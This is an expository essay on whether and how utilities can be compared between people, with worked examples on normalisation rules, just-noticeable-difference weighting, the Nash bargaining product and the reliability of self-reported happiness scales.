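The more varied people's preferences are, the fewer units fit them all. Suppose situations differ only in how many loaves Ann and Ben each get, and each cares only about their own. A common unit could then increase Ann's loaves on almost any schedule and Ben's on almost any other. But if we add Cy, who wants the total to be as large as possible, one of Caradonna and Raines's theorems implies that a unit must add a fixed number of loaves to each share, raise both shares by the same percentage, or combine the two.

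That is a drastic reduction, but it doesn't settle the rate between Ann and Ben, because the fixed numbers can differ. One admissible unit is a loaf for Ann and a loaf for Ben. Another is a loaf for Ann and a thousand for Ben, which means Ben needs a thousand loaves to gain as much as Ann gains from one. Units of this kind allow any exchange rate between Ann and Ben.

Caradonna and Raines get a similar result for people who choose between lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. One kind of virtual commodity shifts a fixed amount of probability towards better prizes. Another multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor. If people's preferences are varied enough, every admissible sum takes one of three forms or combines them: Harsanyi's weighted sum of expected utilities, a sum in which everyone's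 scale has the same length, or the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. The weights in Harsanyi's sum depend on how the unit shifts the probabilities, so here too, the choice of unit determines how much each person's preferences count.

Economists might hope to avoid the choice by putting everything into money at one set of prices. A money-metric utility is the income that would make a household as well off as it is now if prices were fixed at some reference level. Caradonna and Raines imagine three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, which spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. These are the losses for each unit of revenue, for very small taxes:

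| Measure | Tax on first good | Tax on second good | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of money metrics | 1.55 | 1.31 | Second |
| Unit that enlarges the whole basket by a percentage | 0.65 | 0.88 | First |

Caradonna and Raines show that the three money metrics have no common underlying unit, although they all use the same reference prices. The percentage unit fits all three households. It gives less weight than money does to the losses of the richest household, which buys most of the first good.

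But another unit also fits the households' preferences. It leaves the first good unchanged and adds t to the square root of the quantity of the second. It passes both tests for all three households, and the losses then come to about 0.75 for the tax on the first good and 0.66 for the tax on the second, so the planner should tax the second good after all. This unit is bizarre, but because it fits people's preferences, we need some other reason to reject it.

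Caradonna and Raines also don't claim that comparable utilities match what people feel. By their theorem, if Ann and Ben rank every situation in the same way, any common unit gives them the same utility differences, even if Ben were a thousand times as susceptible as Ann. A planner can use the theory to determine when it is consistent to treat utilities as if they had a common unit, but one unit could still do Ben far more good than Ann.

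### Just noticeable differences

In his 1879 article *The Hedonical Calculus*, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked how to distribute goods and work so as to produce the greatest possible happiness. As the unit of pleasure, he proposed the smallest increment a person can perceive, which would count the same whoever feels it and whatever the pleasure is. If one pleasure is twenty such increments above zero and another is ten, then one person enjoying the first counts as much as two people enjoying the second for the same time.

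Edgeworth thought that some people get more pleasure than others from the same goods and should therefore receive more, except in a famine, when shares should be equal. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he compares this to distributing fuel among engines of unequal efficiency. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he modelled individuals as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, after Gustav Fechner, who pioneered the measurement of sensation.

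Edgeworth measured a quantity of happiness by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who feel it. A clock can measure the duration and a census can count the people, but he admitted that intensity was much harder to measure. He called the equality of just-perceivable increments "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that cases we can't tell apart are equally likely.

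Psychologists can at least measure the thresholds. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, typically 75 per cent. Luce brought the idea into the theory of choice in 1956, a year before his remark with Raiffa about the missing outside thing. His example was a cup of coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between any cup and the same cup with one more grain. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, she would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowlful. Luce therefore let a person prefer x to y only when the difference in utility is above a threshold, δ:

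u(x) − u(y) > δ

*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses the threshold to remove the free multiplier. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 1,000, we must also multiply his threshold by 1,000, or the numbers will no longer predict which differences he notices. The number of noticeable steps between two outcomes therefore stays the same. If Ann prefers outcome A to outcome B and Ben prefers B to A, we can compare how many noticeable steps separate the two outcomes for each of them.

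| | Utility difference | Threshold | Noticeable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben, numbers multiplied by 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 |

If one step counts the same for everybody, A is better by 15 steps. It would take four people like Ben to balance Ann's preference, and five to outweigh it. We get this exchange rate from facts about what each of them can tell apart, and couldn't get it from their rankings of outcomes alone.

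### Why should every step count the same?

Argenziano and Gilboa derive the rule that everyone's steps count equally from an axiom they call Consistency. Under this axiom, if a change affects only what Ann consumes, society should prefer it if and only if she does. If she can't tell the difference, the change shouldn't matter to society either. One step for Ann is then just enough to matter to society, and so is one step for Ben, whatever anyone else has. Social welfare is therefore the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold, at least when we compare outcomes that are a whole number of steps apart for everybody.

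The result agrees with many ordinary moral judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres from the parking space to the door, while another driver barely notices them. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents will buy, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice an extra dollar. On this view, the claim that money matters more to the poor is a finding about thresholds, and a government can justify progressive taxes without assuming it.

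Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had reached the same kind of sum from a different axiom. If at least half the population is noticeably better off and nobody is noticeably worse off, he counts the change as an improvement. Now suppose that half the people move up by exactly one step and the other half move down by one. This is the borderline case, and if welfare has no sudden jumps it must stay the same. Two changes of this kind among four people give the following result:

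| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both changes | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects total welfare, so Ann's gain of two steps must exactly balance Dev's loss of two. The same holds for any other pair of people. Argenziano and Gilboa call their sum weighted and Ng calls his unweighted, but Ng points out that the difference is only in notation, since he sets everyone's threshold to one at the start.

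The two sides disagree about which axiom is easier to accept. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom would let society take a cent from someone who doesn't notice and give it to someone who does, which seems deceptive. Ng replies that their sum would approve the same transfer. He also points out that his axiom doesn't support taking an unnoticed cent from each of a million people to make one person rich, because at least half of those affected must noticeably gain. He objects in turn that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing except their own consumption. If Ann's new motorcycle keeps Ben awake, society shouldn't consider only whether she likes it. Ng suggests holding other people's utility fixed instead of their possessions.

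Both axioms, however, assume that everyone's steps matter equally. Under Ng's axiom, a noticeable gain for any half of the population outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other half, even if a step feels bigger to the people losing than to the people gaining. Consistency makes society exactly as sensitive to a change as the person it affects, so one person's smallest noticeable improvement again counts the same as anyone else's. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the axiom implicitly compares people's steps, and they summarise it as "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference). They allow that a society could instead give Ben's steps more weight than Ann's.

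The count also depends on how we define a step. At the usual 75 per cent detection rate, Ann has 20 steps to Ben's 5, so her preference counts four times as much as his. At 90 per cent, she might have 8 and he might have 4, and hers would count only twice as much. The ratio stays constant if both people's chances of detecting a difference rise in the same way as the difference grows, but nothing guarantees this. Argenziano and Gilboa think that choices alone are enough in principle to find the thresholds, but Ng notes that market data are usually too coarse and that researchers would need experiments.

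### Fine discrimination and strong feeling

Suppose we can afford either a fine wine for Ann or a painkiller for Ben. Ann has a trained palate and enjoys the fine wine 20 just-noticeable steps more than her usual cheap one. Ben has a broken leg and can distinguish only five degrees of pain between agony and relief. If we count steps, we should buy the wine. This seems plainly wrong, because each step of relief for Ben matters more than a step of enjoyment for Ann.

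Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a milder case, in which a connoisseur and a layperson share two bottles of wine, one much better than the other. If we count steps, the connoisseur gets the better bottle. They think this seems unfair mainly because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, perhaps after years of being too poor to try it. In their extended model, drinking good wine now refines a person's taste later, so it can be worth giving some to the layperson. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unequal education. But it doesn't help Ben, who won't learn to distinguish finer degrees of pain, and whose pain is no less urgent because he can't.

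A defender of steps could say that Ann's palate distinguishes 20 flavours but that her enjoyment varies much less. That would be a good reply if we had counted differences in taste, but Edgeworth meant differences in pleasure, and someone could be very sensitive to small differences in mild pleasures. The defender could also claim that agony always contains a great many noticeable steps. That may be true of most people, but we would need evidence about pain to show it, because the definition of a step doesn't guarantee it.

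How finely people can discriminate depends on both the strength of the signal and the background noise in their nervous systems. Turning up a radio makes the voices and the hiss louder, so the listener can't make out any more words. If Ben's feelings and the noise in them were both a thousand times as strong as Ann's, he would notice exactly as many steps as she does. If his feelings were as strong as hers but had half as much noise, he would notice about twice as many. Psychologists could therefore measure these steps correctly without knowing how strong either person's feelings are.

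## Can the scale be set by convention?

When no natural unit fits, or too many do, people can still agree on one. A normalisation is a rule that rescales each person's utility function so that we can add the results. The best-known example is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst option 0 and everyone's best option 1:

u′(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the utilities of the n options typically lie from their average, ū:

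u′(x) = u(x) / σ, where σ = √(Σ (u(x) − ū)² / n)

Both rules remove the free multiplier. If we double Ben's numbers, we also double his range and his standard deviation, so dividing by either one gives the same scores as before. But the two rules can favour different options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero-one total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
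| Ann, divided by 0.42 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, divided by 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance total | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |

B wins under the zero-one rule, and A wins under variance normalisation. Ann cares about little except A, so most of her numbers lie close together and her standard deviation is small. Dividing by it stretches her scale to a length of 2.38. Ben likes half the options and dislikes the other half, which gives him a larger standard deviation and a scale of length 2.

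### Hausman's argument against preference theories

People usually defend the zero-one rule as fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave it a different foundation in "The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons", a 1995 article in the journal *Mind*, and then turned it against the theory of well-being that leads to it. According to a machine-written summary that Grilo (2026) posted under the same title, and that Hausman thinks is accurate, the argument has three premises:

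1. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people.
2. The comparisons it gives are ethically unacceptable.
3. If a theory of well-being permits no acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

Most of the article defends the first premise. On the theory Hausman attacks, Ann's preference is satisfied when the world is as she prefers, whatever she feels about it, and her utility is only her position in her own ranking. If we know only the order of each person's ranking, we can compare Ann with Ben at the top and bottom of their rankings but not in between. Counting the options above and below each person's position doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options, and if gambles are options too, there are infinitely many on both sides.

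Cardinal numbers help only if they have limits, since otherwise everyone's position has an infinite distance above and below it. If they do have limits, Hausman thinks the only comparison that makes sense is one where everyone's scale has the same top and bottom. When Ann and Ben are each at the bottom of their rankings, neither has their preferences satisfied to any extent. Anyone who says Ben's bottom is lower must be thinking of something besides his preferences, such as how much he suffers. The same argument applies to the top. The happy person and the depressed person in Sevilla's example therefore count as equally well off, since each has their favourite option.

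Hausman's rule covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options in one decision, and this leads to odd results. Suppose Ann and Ben lead equally pleasant lives and would accept the same gambles over everything that both have thought of. On a scale where the worst of these things is 0 and the best is 10, both their present lives are at 6, so Ben scores 0.6. But Ann has also imagined a heaven that she would place at 20, so she scores 0.3. The rule counts her as half as well off as Ben because she has imagined something better. Hausman accepts that the rule penalises people who are good at imagining bliss, and he counts this against the preference theory.

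He concludes that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of people's actual preferences, and he thinks the same is true, though less obviously, of informed and rational preferences. Parents and doctors do compare people's well-being, but he sees little reason to think they are comparing how well the world satisfies each person's preferences. His argument doesn't affect hedonists, who can say that Ben's worst is worse than Ann's because it hurts more, though they still have to find a unit of pain.

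### Replies to Hausman

Weintraub (1996) argues that Hausman's case for the first premise fails, and that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of the good. Hedonism, for instance, looks vulnerable if no law of nature fixes how intense Ann's pain is compared with Ben's.

The third premise does seem too strong. Barrett and Hausman (1990), in *Making Interpersonal Comparisons Coherently*, point out that many ethical theories require comparisons of how much good different people have. But a moral theory can need a measurement that doesn't exist. Preference theorists could accept that there are facts about how well each life goes but none about how lives compare, and give up any moral theory that adds up the good in different lives.

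In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the first premise because other normalisations are available, including variance normalisation, which they favour. This answers Hausman only in part. Suppose we shift each person's scores to average zero and divide them by their standard deviation. In the example above, Ann then scores −0.65 at D and Ben scores −1, although D is at the bottom of both rankings. Hausman can ask what Ben's extra dissatisfaction consists in. The answer that his other options were better on average doesn't seem to describe how he is doing at D.

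A preference theorist might do better to treat well-being as a sum rather than a proportion, adding up a person's satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength. Someone with many strong desires could then be better off than someone with a few weak ones, even if both get everything they want. Having imagined heaven would no longer lower Ann's measured well-being. But this theory assumes that strength of desire is the same kind of quantity in Ann and Ben, and we would need a common unit for it.

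### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The mathematics is the same, with theories in place of people and degrees of belief in place of numbers of people. They judge normalisations by how well each gives theories an "equal say", and think the zero-one rule does badly.

In one of their cases, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The zero-one rule makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Saving one family covers only a tiny fraction of the utilitarian scale, so under the rule Sophie has to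 tell the truth. Applied to people, the rule similarly favours those who rate every option as excellent or terrible over those who reserve the extremes for rare cases.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make "equal say" precise by treating a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, so they measure a person's say by the distance from her point to the nearest point of complete indifference. If the distance is Euclidean, it is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities, so equal say requires equal variance.

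But if we measure distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that ordinary distance is not obviously right here, though it has the attraction of treating all directions alike. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) proves a related result for voting theory, that only a round geometry respects the natural symmetries of the space of utility functions. This gives some support to ordinary distance, but it doesn't show that everyone's utility function should have the same length.

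The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. If Ann is given slightly more weight, and we know nothing about what other people want, the chance that this tips the decision from y to x is proportional to the gap between her utilities for them, u(x) − u(y). She gains that same amount if it does, so her expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. Adding up the squared gaps for every pair of options gives a multiple of her variance. In the example, the squared gaps on the zero-one scale sum to 2.83 for Ann and 4 for Ben, so by this test the zero-one rule gives Ben too much say. Scaling their utilities to equal variance makes the two sums equal.

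The result depends on counting the size of the gain as well as the chance of winning. If we count only the chance, we should equalise the average gap instead of the average squared gap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count both, and they prefer variance normalisation partly because their two arguments support it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with the same three philosophers, is less confident and says that the search for a principled rule of this kind failed "in a certain sense".

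### Changing the list of options

Option D gives Ann and Ben nothing, and neither rule would ever choose it. But if we delete D and recalculate the standard deviations, the variance totals become 2.22 for A, 2.34 for B and 2.12 for C, so B wins instead of A. The standard deviations change because Ann and Ben both disliked D, and it made up a different share of the options each of them disliked.

Adding D has no effect under the zero-one rule, but adding a different option can change the result. Suppose we add an option E that gives Ann 0 and Ben −1. Ben's range doubles, so his score for A rises to 0.5 while his score for B stays at 1. The totals are 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so A wins. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore change the result under either rule by adding or removing options that nobody will choose.

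Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show that any rule of this type can go round in circles if we apply it afresh to each decision. When there are only two options, every such rule gives each person's preference the same strength, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Their example translates easily to ten people:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
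| 4 | Z | Y | X |
| 3 | X | Z | Y |
| 3 | Y | X | Z |

Y beats X by seven to three, Z beats Y by seven to three, and X beats Z by six to four.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose fixing the scale once, using all the decisions that might ever arise, each weighted by its probability before we had any evidence. This stops the circles and the tampering. It also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another, which is impossible if we rescale everyone for each decision. But the rule becomes much harder to apply, because we need to know where an option falls among everything that could have been on offer. We also need one set of probabilities for everybody, and people disagree about them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs needs a fixed set of probabilities anyway. That is fair, but the exchange rate between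 Ann and Ben will still depend on whose probabilities we use.

### Lying about preferences

Claiming to care a thousand times as much about everything makes no difference under either rule. Under the zero-one rule, though, people can gain by pushing their middling scores to the extremes. Someone whose true scores are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 can report 1, 1, 0 and 0, and so support her second choice as strongly as her first. Under variance normalisation the same report has a drawback, because it raises her standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.5 and so shrinks the distance between her best and worst options from 2.77 to 2.

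Under certain conditions, honesty is actually the best policy. Suppose Ben has only a small effect on the total and thinks any two options are equally likely to be nearly tied. His expected benefit from reporting r when his true utilities are u is then proportional to

Σ (r(x) − r(y))(u(x) − u(y))

summed over all pairs of options. Because the rule fixes the variance of his report, this sum is largest when the reported gaps are proportional to the true ones.

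In our example, however, Ben knows that the contest is between A and B. If he pretends not to care about C and reports 0, 1, 0 and 0, his standard deviation falls to 0.43 and his score for B rises to 2.31. B's total becomes 2.55, against 2.38 for A, so B wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation is vulnerable to lying if it always picks an option that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, unless it follows only one person's wishes.

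### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that requires no common unit. The bargainers first identify a fallback, d, which is what will happen if they fail to agree. They then choose the option x that maximises the product of their gains over it:

(u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(d)) × (u_Ben(x) − u_Ben(d))

Any constant we add to Ben's utilities drops out of the subtraction. If we multiply his utilities by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times as large, so the same option still wins.

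Suppose Ann and Ben will end up with D if they can't agree. The product is then 0.1 for B and zero for every other option. A lottery that gives A a 4/9 chance and B a 5/9 chance has a higher product, about 0.28, because it is worth 0.5 to Ann and about 0.56 to Ben.

The lottery implies an exchange rate, even though nobody put one in. If we divide Ann's utilities by her gain of 0.5 and Ben's by his gain of 5/9, A and B each have a total of exactly 2, so a sum on this scale would make them equally good. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls Nash's solution a collective normalisation. Ann's scale depends on what Ben wants as well as on what she wants. (As Caradonna and Raines found, adding up utilities in one kind of virtual commodity can also lead to the Nash product.)

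The solution is very sensitive to the fallback. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing £100 and will get nothing if they disagree. Each values every extra pound as much as the last. The product of their gains is largest when they take £50 each. Now suppose that Ann can also destroy £60 of Ben's savings if the talks fail. If she takes £a, her gain is a and his is 100 − a + 60, so the product is largest when she takes £80. She receives an extra £30 because of a threat she never has to carry out. We could rule out threats when choosing the fallback, but then we would need a view about what each person is entitled to.

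The Nash product can also favour the rich without any threats. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing £100. Ann is rich enough that her utility rises in proportion to what she receives, while Ben is poor and his utility is the square root of what he receives. The product a × √(100 − a) is largest when Ann takes about £67 and Ben £33. Ben's first few pounds matter so much to him that he would settle for little rather than risk getting nothing. In the argument for redistribution that Robbins attacked, the importance of those first few pounds is a reason to give the poor man more.

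### Measuring welfare or sharing influence

A split of £67 and £33 may be reasonable as a prediction of how Ann and Ben will bargain, or as a settlement both could accept, but it would be a perverse measure of how much good the money does.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for normalisations in general. Someone who uses the zero-one rule might believe that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good and their worst equally bad. She might instead believe that a few people have vastly stronger preferences than the rest, but deliberately scale down their utilities because she thinks it unfair for them to dominate every decision. Or she might believe that there is no fact about how people's utilities compare and want a scale on which they can still reach an equitable agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between these aims, and they disagree among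 themselves about whether "equal say" bears on how theories really compare.

Their arguments fit the last two aims much better. Distance from indifference and the power to tip a decision are both measures of influence, and it is natural to want people to have equal influence. An election gives everyone one vote without implying that the result matters equally to every voter. Equal influence could serve as a measure of welfare only if everyone had the same amount at stake overall, and the arguments for equal influence don't support that claim.

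The gap is widest when we rescale everyone for each decision. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between two paints for a shared office. Ann slightly prefers the blue, and Ben is badly allergic to it. With only two options, both rules treat the choice as a tie. If we instead set the scale over all possible decisions, Ben's allergy takes up far more of his scale than the colour does of Ann's, so both rules favour the other paint. This scale uses real facts about what matters most to each person, and settles by convention only the overall strength of each person's feelings, which choices can't reveal.

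It may be sensible to guess that two healthy adults feel equally strongly overall. But suppose depression has flattened Ben's feelings so that everything matters a tenth as much to him as to Ann. Both rules stretch his scale until it matches hers. This is easy to defend as a way of sharing influence, since nobody should lose a vote by being ill, but it overestimates how much a policy would help him by a factor of ten.

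## What do measurements of pain and happiness show?

Governments and charities usually measure how people feel by asking them to rate their happiness, life satisfaction or pain from 0 to 10. If a rating means the same thing whoever gives it, we already have a common unit and can add people's scores. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), sceptics still doubt that one person's "6 out of 10" means the same as another's.

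### Four conditions for a common scale

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, lists four conditions that ratings must meet before we can compare them in this way:

1. The feeling comes in amounts, so that one experience can be stronger than another by some definite amount.
2. Equal steps on the scale stand for equal changes in the feeling.
3. Each person's 0 and 10 keep the same meaning over time.
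4. Everybody's 0 and 10 stand for the same strengths of feeling.

Plant, a philosopher, compares scales to measuring sticks. The first condition is that there can be a stick, the second that it is straight, the third that its length doesn't change, and the fourth that everyone's stick is equally long. The fourth condition also requires the sticks to start in the same place. Suppose Ben's 0 and 10 each stand for a slightly happier state than Ann's but are the same distance apart. Their scales then have unit comparability, because a one-point gain is the same for both, but they lack level comparability, because Ben is happier when both answer 6.

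Plant thinks people can meet the fourth condition because they want to be understood. Nobody can learn how Ann feels from a number that only she can interpret. But she can't ask the other respondents what they mean by 10, so she has to guess how they will read the scale and hope they guess the same. The economist Thomas Schelling set his students a similar problem, in which two strangers have to meet in New York without agreeing on a time or place beforehand. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station.

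People rating their happiness need to settle on the same meaning for 10 without consulting one another. It can't mean the greatest happiness that is logically possible, because there is no such limit. The laws of nature may set a limit, but nobody knows where it is. If 10 means the happiest a person has ever been, they will have no higher number for a better day. Plant concludes that people will set the ends of the scale at the happiest and unhappiest that anyone actually gets, with equal steps between them. People's guesses about these limits will differ a little, but he expects the errors to cancel out in a large group.

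He finds some support in a worldwide survey that asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The answers cover the whole ladder in roughly a bell curve, with some bunching at the top. If people had taken the ladder to cover a much wider range of lives, their answers would have crowded into the middle, and with a much narrower range they would have piled up at the ends. But the question described the top as "the best possible life for you", and people who measured their lives against their own limits could have produced the same curve.

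The Happier Lives Institute, with Plant's involvement, later asked people what they took the ends of the scale to mean. In its pilot survey, 128 people in Britain rated their satisfaction with life and then chose from several meanings for the endpoints. For 10, about 42 per cent chose the most satisfied they personally could become, and 34 per cent chose the most satisfied any human could possibly be. The option closest to Plant's proposal, the most satisfied anyone is or ever was, was not a popular choice, though some who chose the most that is humanly possible may have meant much the same thing. But people who use their own limits are using the kind of scale that Plant says would make answers incomparable. Only 70 per cent gave 0 and 10 meanings of the same scope. The researchers suspect that some participants had never thought about the endpoints before being asked.

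A shared definition of the scale might also fail to give people a shared unit. If Ben feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann, he will imagine the happiest person's joy as that much stronger too, so his 10 will stand for far more happiness than hers.

Plant thinks such large differences between humans are unlikely. Evolution should favour whatever range of sensitivity best helps a species survive, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. This is a good reason to expect everyone to feel some pain, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to feel it equally strongly. Natural selection works through behaviour, and multiplying all of Ben's feelings by the same number wouldn't change what he does. Plant's remark that producing feelings uses energy may be a better reason. If stronger feelings use more, then feelings stronger than necessary would waste energy.

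He also argues that random differences between people would cancel in large samples. Let r be the gain a person reports and s the amount of happiness that one of their points stands for. The average true gain in a group is then

mean(s × r) = mean(s) × mean(r) + cov(s, r)

where the last term, the covariance, is zero if s is unrelated to r. If it is zero in two groups of patients and their average s is the same, a hospital can tell which of two treatments does more good by comparing average reports. It needn't know how any one patient compares with another. But averages wouldn't tell a doctor which of two patients in the waiting room is suffering more.

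### Are the steps even?

People seem to use some scales evenly. Plant describes a study in which Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks had a correlation of 0.8 with measured height, and the relationship was almost linear. In another experiment, people placed labels such as "bad" and "very good" at roughly equal intervals on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

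Plant's best evidence about feelings comes from people who rated their mood twice, a week apart. Happy people's ratings changed about as much as unhappy people's. If each step on the scale stood for twice as much happiness as the step below, the mood of someone at 8 would have to vary about 2⁵, or 32, times as much as the mood of someone at 3 to produce equal changes in their ratings. That seems unlikely, although nobody can directly check whether the two people's moods truly vary by the same amount.

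In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, 56 per cent of participants said they used the satisfaction scale evenly. The researchers also asked what height, number of friends and income would count as a 0, a 5 and a 10. The last column below compares the distance from 5 to 10 with the distance from 0 to 5.

| | Average for 0 | Average for 5 | Average for 10 | Upper half ÷ lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
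| Height | 138 cm | 169 cm | 197 cm | 0.9 |
| Friends | 1.8 | 9.9 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| Income | £12,352 | £32,888 | £176,960 | 7.0 |

The Happier Lives Institute regards its overall results as tentative evidence that people use scales roughly evenly. That is a fair description of how people rated height but not income, even allowing for a few enormous answers that raised the average for a score of 10. It is hard to say whether people treat happiness more like height or income.

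This matters because uneven steps can reverse comparisons between groups, as Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose half the people in one town answer 5 and half answer 9, while everyone in a second town answers 8. The averages are 7 and 8, so the second town looks happier. Now let f(5), f(8) and f(9) be the amounts of happiness that these answers stand for. The first town is really happier if

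f(9) − f(8) > f(8) − f(5)

so the single step from 8 to 9 would have to be larger than the three steps from 5 to 8 put together.

We could avoid this kind of reversal by comparing two towns only when one has at least as large a share of people as the other at or above every number on the scale. That town then can't fall behind, however we stretch the steps between numbers. But Bond and Lang also argue that happiness has no logical maximum, so people who answer 10 may differ enormously in how happy they are, and a few ecstatic people in one town could outweigh everyone else.

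Plant replies that Bond and Lang offer no evidence that people use scales this way. According to the Happier Lives Institute, Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed in 2021 that reversals would require very uneven scales, which they think are improbable. Bond and Lang are right that the ratings alone can't rule this out, but other evidence about how people use scales makes the more extreme possibilities unlikely.

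*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares people's ratings with what they did later, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This would be unlikely if people picked their numbers arbitrarily. It gives some support to the idea that each step on the scale marks an equal change in feeling, though the chance of leaving a job need not rise in proportion to misery. Like other evidence from people's choices, it doesn't show whether one person's feelings are stronger overall than another's.

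### Correcting people's use of numbers

In one European comparison that Plant cites, 64 per cent of Danes and 16 per cent of French people said they were very satisfied with their lives. The Danes may be happier, or they may just say "very satisfied" more readily. To tell which, researchers ask both groups to rate the same vignettes. One describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart trouble, just enough money, and ten grandchildren who visit him regularly.

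Suppose the Danes rate their own lives 1.5 points higher than the French do, and also rate John's life 1.2 points higher. If both groups picture his life the same way, the 1.2 points must come from the Danes using the scale more generously. Subtracting them leaves a real difference of 0.3 points. When Angelini and colleagues made this kind of correction in 2014, the difference between the Danes and the French disappeared.

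The subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first, which the Happier Lives Institute calls interpersonal equivalence, is that differences in how people picture John are unrelated to the characteristics researchers are comparing, such as nationality. If the French think loneliness is worse than the Danes do, they may give John a lower score because they think he is less satisfied, and the subtraction will then remove a real difference in opinion. The second assumption is that people rate John on the same scale they use for themselves.

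Vignettes about feelings may reduce this problem. In the pilot, 64 people rated three vignettes from an earlier study, which focus on circumstances such as income and back pain, and 50 of them ranked the characters in the intended order. Another 64 people rated new vignettes that said more about the characters' feelings, and all of them ranked the characters as intended. But people can agree on the order and still disagree about how satisfied each character is.

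Plant distrusts the vignettes because two other methods contradict them. John Helliwell and colleagues found that income, social ties, corruption and other conditions predicted life satisfaction in much the same way worldwide. If a given improvement does people equal good everywhere, then everyone's scale has the same length. Another study found that immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries had life satisfaction similar to that of Canadians, wherever they came from, which suggests that they had been using the same scale all along.

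The second inference assumes that people don't change their scale when they move. But on Plant's account, people answer so that others will understand them, which gives a newcomer to Canada a reason to learn what Canadians mean by 7. Her answers could come to resemble theirs either because her life has improved or because she has learned the local scale.

A similar problem arises in comparing one person's ratings at different times. Plant imagines Sam, a professional tennis player who rates his happiness at 8. An accident ends Sam's career, and a year later he rates his happiness at 8 again. He may have adapted and be as happy as before, or he may be less happy and have lowered the level of happiness he counts as a 10.

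Plant thinks memory counts against such changes in general. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik asked Germans who had rated their satisfaction for years to pick the graph that best showed how it had changed. Their choices broadly matched their past ratings. If their scales had shifted, they would have had to misremember their past satisfaction in a way that hid the shift. However, Prati and Senik also found that happy people tended to remember more improvement in their lives than their ratings showed.

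In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, which helps avoid disagreements about what makes a life go well. Some of those in the pilot ask how dark a circle is, or how much of a square is filled with triangles. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in how people used scales, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. This weakens Plant's hope that such differences cancel, because they won't cancel when we compare groups that use scales differently.

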